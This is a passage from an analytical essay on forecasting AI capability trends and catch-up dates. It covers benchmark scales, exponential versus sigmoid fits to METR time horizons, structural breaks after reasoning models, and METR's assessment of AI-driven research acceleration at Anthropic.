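Changing the mix of tests can also change which system is ahead. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 was one point ahead of Fable 5 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and two points behind it on the ECI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Later in the year, TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that Artificial Analysis had revised its index twice within a week, removing a saturated test and adding new ones. The revisions cut Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra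 from five points to two and then to zero. A catch-up date calculated from those three gaps would have reflected changes to the index rather than changes in the models' abilities.

### Choosing a scale

The choice of measure should start from what the user needs. An airline considering an automatic pilot cares about the rate of rare failures, so it should use an error rate on a logarithmic scale. A laboratory looking for new ideas may benefit from a system that succeeds one time in ten, so percent correct is a reasonable measure. Someone who wants to hand whole projects to an AI system needs a measure of how long a task it can complete. If cost matters, the comparison should include it, because systems with equal scores can differ in cost. TRT Haber reported that when GPT-6 Astra drew level with Fable 5.1, it cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

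Even with a single method, the date for matching humans also depends on which skill is measured. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities and compares models with several levels of human performance. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models had already passed every human level. On agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions, the best were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in summer 2026. On fluid intelligence, a straight-line projection reaches the top human levels in 2027 and 2028. Four of the ten runs settled on a somewhat different solution, which moved the dates by a few months to years.

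When several measures would work, we can prefer the one that has given steady trends on data left out of the fit. The forecaster first has to convert every forecast to a common unit, because an error of two percentage points can't be compared with an error of two doublings. It also helps to check what "linear" means in published tests. For example, Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's task lengths before comparing how well different curves fit them, so a straight line there means exponential growth in hours.

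We can compare the four scales using scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. The best model scored 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025, and by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%, according to Lee. On each scale, we can draw a straight line through those two scores, using the models' release dates, and forecast the score of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The forecast is 53.7% using percent correct, 56.5% using log odds, 51.4% using the log error rate and 49.9% using tasks per failure. The actual score was 53.3%, as The Decoder reported, so the percent-correct forecast was closest. But Claude Opus 5 scored only 53% in late July, when the forecast was 57% using percent correct and 54% using the log error rate. If no other model had scored higher by then, the log error rate forecast was the closer of the two for that date.

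A test this short can't show which scale is best, so it is better to report the date on more than one. When extended, the lines in percent correct and log odds both reach a score of 90% around the end of August 2027. The line in log error rate reaches it in February 2030, and the line in tasks per failure reaches it in April 2039. If some of the questions are faulty, as on MMLU, the true date could be later than the first three projections, or a score of 90% could be impossible.

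## Exponential and saturating curves

Forecasters disagree about how long AI progress can remain exponential. A quantity that grows exponentially follows

y(t) = y₀ × e^(rt)

where y₀ is today's value and r is the growth rate. It doubles every 0.69/r years, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A logistic curve, or sigmoid, begins in almost the same way but has a ceiling, K:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

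The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, t₀. Yearly gains grow until then and shrink afterward.

The growth rate of a logistic curve is r × (1 − y/K), so when y reaches a tenth of the ceiling K, the rate has fallen by only a tenth. A quantity that doubled every 7 months at the start now doubles every 7.8 months and is 10% below its original exponential curve. Few AI measurements are precise enough to detect either difference, but only 22 months later the quantity will be at half its ceiling and growing at half its original rate.

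Estimating the height of the ceiling is harder still. Suppose three successive models from one developer, each released a year apart, can complete tasks of one hour, two hours and about four hours. If the third figure is exactly 4 hours, growth is exponential and there is no ceiling. If it is 3.95 hours, the logistic curve through the three points has a ceiling of 80 hours. At 3.9 hours the ceiling is 40, and at 3.8 it is 20. Above 4 hours, no logistic curve fits. A 5% error in one measurement can therefore decide whether the projection has a ceiling of 20 hours or none.

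METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic trend to its data. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also points out that growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling would hardly have slowed either.

### What each shape means for catching up

Suppose a leader can complete eight-hour tasks and a follower two-hour tasks, and both task lengths double every six months. The gap is 6 hours today and will be 24 hours in a year, when the leader reaches 32 hours and the follower 8. But the follower always lags by one year, because it needs two doublings to reach the leader's current level. As long as the exponential growth rates stay equal, the gap in task length keeps widening and the follower never catches up.

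If the follower doubles every four months instead, it catches up in two years, when both can complete 128-hour tasks. The catch-up formula still works for exponential growth if it uses logarithms. The time to catch up is the logarithm of the ratio between the two levels, divided by the difference between the growth rates. Measured in hours, the gap widens from 6 to 19 over the first 17 months, then closes in the next seven. For most of the two years, extending the gap's recent trend would therefore lead to the conclusion that the follower would never catch up.

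When both systems approach the same ceiling, the gap closes because the leader slows down. For example, if the ceiling is 100 points and a follower at 20 is always one year behind a leader at 50 on the same logistic curve, the gap is 30 points now, 30 after one year, 14 after two and 4 after three. The follower never fully catches up, so the catch-up date depends on how small a gap counts as parity. Catching up takes a little under three years if parity means a gap of 5 points, and about four years if it means a gap of 1. In the ARC-AGI example, where the test imposed the ceiling, the models' abilities stayed as far apart as before. If the ability itself has a ceiling, as with playing draughts perfectly, the systems' abilities do converge.

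A follower may also have a lower ceiling than the leader. Suppose the leader has stopped at 70 hours, while the follower is at 6 hours, currently doubles every six months and has a ceiling of 60. An exponential projection has the follower catching up in 21 months, although it can never pass 60 hours. The mistake is hard to notice in time. After 17 months the follower is at 30 hours instead of the projected 43, and that gap is still too small to detect with a measurement that could be wrong by a factor of two.

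### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the argument about which curve AI progress follows concerns METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which expresses what AI systems can do in terms of human working time.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks. It times them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate. The participants don't know the projects beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

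Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The probability that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This curve is also logistic, but it describes how one model copes with tasks of different lengths. It has no bearing on whether progress from one model to the next is logistic.

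The same fit gives a horizon for any success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a tenth of it if β is 0.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over one hour. The 50% rate is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's 50% horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

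METR plots the logarithm of the time horizon against release date for the models that led when they came out, and fits a straight line. In the original data, from a suite of 170 tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 7.4 doublings, or about four years at that pace, and Kwa and colleagues predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. They also tried a hyperbola, which grows faster than any exponential, and a straight line fitted to the horizon in hours, but both fitted much worse.

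### A sigmoid through the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged the exponential trend. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025). The fitted curve had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025.

METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve must have passed through about 100 minutes in early June. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

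Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a horizon is the product of two components:

horizon = base ability × (1 + contribution of reasoning)

Each component follows its own sigmoid. Base ability comes from the amount of data, model size and similar factors, while the reasoning component applies only to models trained to reason. The fitted inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, so growth could still be rapid for some months in this version.

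Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, because a new component takes off as an older one levels off. The product levels off after the last inflection. On this view, extending METR's straight line amounts to forecasting that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving. I don't think that forecast is absurd, and Ge and colleagues describe continued exponential growth as plausible. But a good fit to past horizons does little to support a claim about future inventions.

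The table gives the errors of the fitted curves. The typical miss is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Curve | Mean squared error (minutes²) | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Product of two sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Product with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
| Product with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The comparison is biased towards the single sigmoid, which appears to fit far better. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their models have more parameters and that they measured every error on the data used for fitting.

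Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so a 20% error adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors. A 100% error on the original GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. A handful of models released within about a year therefore largely determine the curve. Growth over so short a period looks close to a straight line, and a sigmoid is straightest around its inflection. The fit was therefore likely to put an inflection there whether or not progress was about to slow.

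A typical miss of five minutes is also suspiciously small. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so a curve that passes within five minutes of most estimates is probably fitting some of the noise. The intervals somewhat exaggerate this problem, because the models attempt largely the same tasks and their estimates share some of the error.

Horizons might also keep growing even if accuracy levels off. Suppose a long task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of finishing 138. The horizon doubles whenever the error rate halves, even when accuracy per step is close to its ceiling. Ge and colleagues cite research that describes this effect, but their own model doesn't include it.

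### How the curves compare with later models

In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. This was above the implied ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes, but the estimate's interval was too wide to rule that ceiling out.

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, came in February 2026. By then METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5 hours 10 minutes, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. A plateau at this level is therefore unlikely, though the margin is narrow.

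In May, METR added its next record-setter, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was about four hours. Its 50% horizon must be at least 16 hours unless its success rate falls unusually steeply with task length (a β above 1). METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, a horizon several times the single sigmoid's ceiling is enough to reject that curve, about three months after it was published.

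The seven-month exponential also predicted too little progress. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025, it gives about 3.6 hours a year later, less than a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. The faster pace METR has measured since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, gives about 7 hours. The sigmoid and the original exponential made fairly similar predictions for early 2026, so the Opus 4.6 estimate is evidence that progress was faster than both predicted, not that the original trend was right.

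In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because recent progress looked faster. In March she judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A horizon estimate of 12 hours had come out less than two months into the year, though she didn't take it literally.

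The product of two sigmoids is harder to test because its projection matched METR's trend until about July 2026, so only later results can distinguish them. If base ability had levelled off by then, the horizon could at most roughly double after the June inflection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, used much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau, but less than five months had passed since the two curves diverged.

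The update also found that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exponential trend in programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer, may therefore not hold for tasks that need judgment. A follower could match people at coding long before it matches them at choosing what to build.

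A slowdown can also be a shift from one exponential to a slower one, rather than a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. For the first few months, such a shift would look much like the start of a sigmoid's plateau, but the two would lead to very different forecasts five years ahead.

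### How much the noise leaves open

Longer tasks are harder to measure because METR has few of them and people take a long time to complete them. Its suite from January 2026 contains 228 tasks, of which 31 take people at least eight hours. METR had timed people successfully on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. None of the tasks takes longer than about 30 hours.

METR (2026) examined how much its results depend on choices in the analysis, focusing on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

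The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the best-fitting curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and some doubled the 80% horizons.

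Errors in the human times may also inflate the highest horizons. METR found that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, just as an unusually fast run of progress is likely to include some luck. One correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

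If horizons double every seven months, reducing a horizon by 40% equals less than five months of progress. The choice of tasks matters more. At the same pace, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is about 8 months of progress below the central estimate and the top is about 16 months above it.

Even METR's noisy data support the fairly strong conclusion that growth in time horizons had not stopped by early 2026. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon was at the top of that range and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom of its own, horizons still tripled in the year between them, doubling every seven and a half months. The opposite extremes give a doubling time of less than two months. The data are therefore too imprecise to show whether growth had sped up a little or enormously.

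Suppose the horizons of two models could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the lag between the models is uncertain by about nine months either way. Testing both models on the same tasks removes part of the error, but open-weight models usually trail closed ones by only a few months. METR has measured some open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, although Costa's records contain none of these results. We can tell from their horizons that a model is far behind, but the horizons are too imprecise to predict whether it will catch up in the spring or the autumn.

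The essay *How to game the METR plot* warns against comparing open with closed models, or America with China, from 14 samples. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Lee points out that measuring longer tasks would be expensive. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare the time.

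### Shorter horizons in real work

Another objection is that the measured trend may be real but describe the wrong kind of task. In November 2026, Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the tasks AI systems can complete in real research are much shorter than the popular charts suggest. He used data OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

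Naam compared these figures with 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. The extrapolated horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapidly accelerating AI progress, was more than 100 times too high on this comparison.

Part of the difference is expected, because METR's participants are new to each project. Naam notes that an expert in the field could often finish the same task much faster, perhaps by a factor of ten, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Some of the gap comes from extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements, since the longest 80% horizon on the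 chart Naam shows is four hours.

A constant gap would only delay an exponential trend. Closing a factor of 33 takes about five doublings, or 32 months at the seven-month pace and 22 months at the faster pace since 2023. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth makes up such differences quickly. More importantly, he claims that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

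The underlying data are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) published success rates by task length in September, and OpenAI updated them in November. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March. At these success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend.

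Both findings can be true. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to those success rates, treating each group of tasks as having one typical length, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which matches Naam's estimate for October. Agents improved a lot at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable at easy ones. These estimates are weak because they rest on only four success rates, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than the ones measured. On METR's own tasks, however, the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

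OpenAI's figures also have problems that METR's don't. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the September report left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The report also found that researchers handed over more ambitious work as the agents improved. If tasks of a given length became harder over the year, the success rates understate progress. On the other hand, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report. Success rates also depend on the mix of work. In the November update, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

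A projected date depends heavily on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%. If both of the rough trends from OpenAI's data continued exponentially, agents would reach an eight-hour horizon in about nine months at 50% success, but in nearly eight years at 80%.

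## New architectures and training methods that break the trend

All the curves so far assume that a single process produced every score. Changing a system's architecture or training method changes that process, which creates a structural break, and older scores may no longer describe later progress. Forecasters who ignore the break get the closing rate wrong, and those who discard all the earlier scores often do too.

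### A slope that neither version had

Suppose a follower scores 100 in January, February and March. Its developer then installs a new version, which scores 200 in April, May and June. Neither version improved while it was in use, but a least-squares line through the six readings rises by about 26 points a month. If the leader stays at 400, the line reaches that score about seven months after June.

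The line appears to fit well, since it accounts for 77% of the variation in the scores and an ordinary significance test rejects a slope of zero at the 5% level. If the new version keeps scoring 200 until December, the fitted gain drops to 9 points a month. A forecaster might then report a slowdown, though neither the slowdown nor the earlier monthly growth would be real.

A gain of 26 points a month could still be a fair estimate of the long-run rate. If a developer releases a new version every three months and each scores 100 points higher than the last, it gains an average of 33 points a month. But six readings that include only one jump give almost no information about how often jumps happen.

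A break can also hide progress. Suppose the old version scores 100, 110 and 120 in three successive months, and its replacement gets the same three scores over the next three. Each version gains 10 points a month, but a line fitted to all six scores rises only 2.3 points a month. Something like this can happen when a team replaces mature hand-written code with a neural network, as Tesla did with its driving software.

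The usual remedy is to fit a line that can change at the break:

score = a + bt + cD + dDt

Here t is the time since the break, and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The jump is c, the old rate is b, and the new rate is b + d. If scores stay at 100 before the break and at 200 after it, the fit gives a jump of 100 points and a rate of zero on both sides.

A new method can delay catch-up much more by raising the leader's rate of progress than by giving the leader a single jump. In the invented race with a four-year wait, a jump of 5 points for the leader extends the wait to five years. If the method instead doubles the leader's rate from 3 points a year to 6, the gap closes by 2 points a year rather than 5, and the wait becomes ten years.

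### Too few readings after the break

A forecaster who uses only the readings since the break avoids the false slope but has less data. The table shows the 95% margin of error on a monthly rate when readings scatter around the trend line by about 10 points and the forecaster must estimate that scatter from the same readings.

| Monthly readings since the break | Margin on the monthly rate (points) |
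|---|---|
| 3 | ±90 |
| 4 | ±19 |
| 6 | ±6.6 |
| 12 | ±1.9 |

If the true rate is 5 points a month, distinguishing it from zero takes about seven readings. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that including some data from before the break can improve forecasts. The old data bias the estimate but also make it less noisy, and when the break is small, the reduction in noise outweighs the bias.

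It is also hard to tell whether a break has happened. Chow's *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960) provides a standard test for a break at a known date. Forecasters usually choose the date by looking at the chart, which makes them more likely to mistake noise for a break. Andrews's *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993) provides the higher thresholds the test then needs. For a single coefficient, the threshold more than doubles.

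Ho and colleagues tried to detect breaks in artificial data built to resemble AI benchmark scores. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the runs that contained none. If one period in four really contained a doubling and the method always caught it, fewer than half of the accelerations it reported would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate, which seems about right.

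Anthropic ran into the shortage of data when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It used its own version of the ECI to compare its models' rates of progress before and after a possible break. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. A further gain of 20 points would take about eight months at 28.8 points a year and less than four at 67.4.

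The steeper figure depends almost entirely on one new model. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump in Mythos Preview's score into an increase in METR's time horizon, from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours two months later. METR's tasks were too short to confirm the 87-hour estimate.

### When early leads reverse in controlled experiments

Machine-learning researchers can study a cleaner version of the catch-up problem by training two methods on the same data, checking which is ahead early, and continuing to train both to see which ends up ahead. A learning curve plots a method's performance against the amount of data or training it has had.

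Suppose method A's error rate is n^(−0.25) after n training examples, and method B's is 3 × n^(−0.4). With 100 examples, A makes errors 32% of the time and B 48%. With 10,000, A makes errors 10% of the time and B 7.5%. The curves cross at about 1,500 examples. Both curves are straight lines on logarithmic scales, so the catch-up formula predicts the crossing exactly, as long as each method stays on its line.

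Researchers have long known about crossings like this. In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) compared two standard methods on 36 datasets. Logistic regression tended to win with little data and decision trees with more, often on the same dataset. Comparing the methods at a single data size could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong one for other sizes.

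Real learning curves do not always follow simple trends. Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2022) built the Learning Curve Database (LCDB) from 20 classification methods on 246 datasets. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) describes a successor with more finely spaced readings and newer methods. In the successor, about one curve in seven departed from the expected shape to a statistically significant degree, nearly twice the earlier estimate. Some got worse with more data, and others improved slowly before speeding up. These departures were far more common with some methods than others, and they made it harder to extrapolate curves and to choose the best method.

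Extrapolation can still be useful. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding Up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks by Extrapolation of Learning Curves*, combined 11 types of curve to forecast how well a network would perform at the end of training. They stopped a run if it had less than a 5% chance of beating the best network so far, which roughly halved the time needed to find good settings. Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2023) trained a model on millions of artificial curves to extrapolate learning curves, which made the search two to six times faster on 45 of 53 datasets.

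Deciding which training runs to stop early is easier than predicting when one system will catch up with another, since a rough forecast is enough to rule out most of the weak runs. But it can also rule out a network that improves late. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular arithmetic. It got nearly every training example right within a thousand steps but needed close to a million to do as well on examples it hadn't seen. A rule based on its early progress on unseen examples would have stopped it long before then.

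The ranking of architectures can also change as they grow. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues compared transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. An LSTM processes text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can use earlier words directly. Both predicted words near the start of a passage about equally well, but later in the passage the transformers kept improving with more context after the LSTMs had stopped improving. A test on short passages would therefore have missed the main difference.

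Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best one changed with size. The standard transformer improved most reliably as it grew, although it was not always the best at a given size. A forecaster who had seen only the small models would have had good reason to choose a different architecture.

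More recent work suggests that the size of a break can depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested at small scale explained less than a tenfold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers explained most of the rest, because its benefit grows with computing power. Researchers could therefore have measured that benefit correctly in a small experiment in 2017 and still badly underestimated how large it would be at the scale of 2023.

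The ranking may still change. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that a redesigned LSTM achieved lower error than transformers for the same training compute, at up to 7 billion parameters. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM, so an independent comparison at larger sizes would be useful.

### The faster trend since reasoning models

Outside controlled experiments, several things tend to change at once. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models brought both a jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. By June 2026, the best model's ECI score was 18 points above the extended non-reasoning trend. Roughly 14 of those points came from the extra 8 points a year since September 2024, which leaves about 4 for the initial jump. The faster rate therefore contributed much more than the jump, and its effect was still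 growing.

Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" is shorthand for several changes made in the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and gave models more computing power when answering. The acceleration also appeared on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as two separate lines, so the new rate is uncertain.

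The date of the break is also uncertain. When Ho and colleagues estimated it from the data instead of fixing it in advance, they got April 2024, five months before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. The rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they required before reporting an acceleration. Something else may have already sped up progress by April, or the early date may be an artefact of the method. The fitted line can bend but not jump, so it has to start bending early to reach points that have jumped.

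METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but part of it came from a change in the tasks. The horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the original tasks and every 131 days (interval 107 to 161) on the January 2026 set, Time Horizon 1.1. To create the new set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for recent models, which made the trend steeper. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect.

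The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, or 1.9 doublings a year, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. For the period since 2023, the old tasks gave 2.2 doublings a year and the new ones give 2.8. About three fifths of the apparent speed-up over the long-run trend therefore appeared with the revision. METR considers the new set better, so the higher rate may well be closer to the truth, but the rise from 2.2 to 2.8 reflects the revision rather than faster improvement in the models.

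The starting year of the trend matters just as much. Since 2024, horizons have doubled every 89 days on the new tasks. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings from the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Reaching it would take two years at the long-run pace, 16 months at the pace since 2023 and 11 months at the pace since 2024.

An overall trend can accelerate even if each of its parts keeps growing at the same rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from the revenue of AI companies. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Similarly, a trend line through record-setting models can get steeper when a faster-improving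 developer takes the lead, even if no developer has changed pace.

### METR's study of Anthropic

If AI systems do part of the research behind their successors, the rate of progress may change without any new architecture. METR looked for such a change at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

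METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

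METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, about 80% according to Infobae (2026), with high uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR also thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

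The result depends partly on models the public has never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these include three that finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace, but he thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders who fit a trend to public releases may therefore notice a change in rate months after the developer does.

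Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate very little weight. Staff answered the polls with little effort, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. For example, researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Outsiders cannot check most of the study, which is its biggest weakness. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too, but he accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify. He agreed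 that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to tell by how much.

METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. The estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if automation is still speeding up research. I trust the direction of the result considerably more than the factor of two, because several kinds of evidence support the direction, while the size depends on an index and a baseline that could both be misleading.

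Whether and when a rival catches up with Anthropic depends heavily on where in the range from 1.3 to 3 the speedup falls. Anthropic had been gaining about 15 points a year on its index. Suppose a rival is 10 points behind and gains 20 a year. The rival would catch up in two years at Anthropic's old rate, but in 20 years if Anthropic is now 1.3 times as fast. If Anthropic is twice as fast, the rival falls a further 10 points behind every year.

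Even those figures assume that Anthropic's new rate will hold. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the rate could keep rising, and a straight line fitted after October 2025 would soon stop matching it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

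### Computer Go before and after AlphaGo

The board game Go is a complete historical case, with a fixed human standard and a well-known break in the trend. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones a program needs to beat a professional roughly measures the gap in skill between them.

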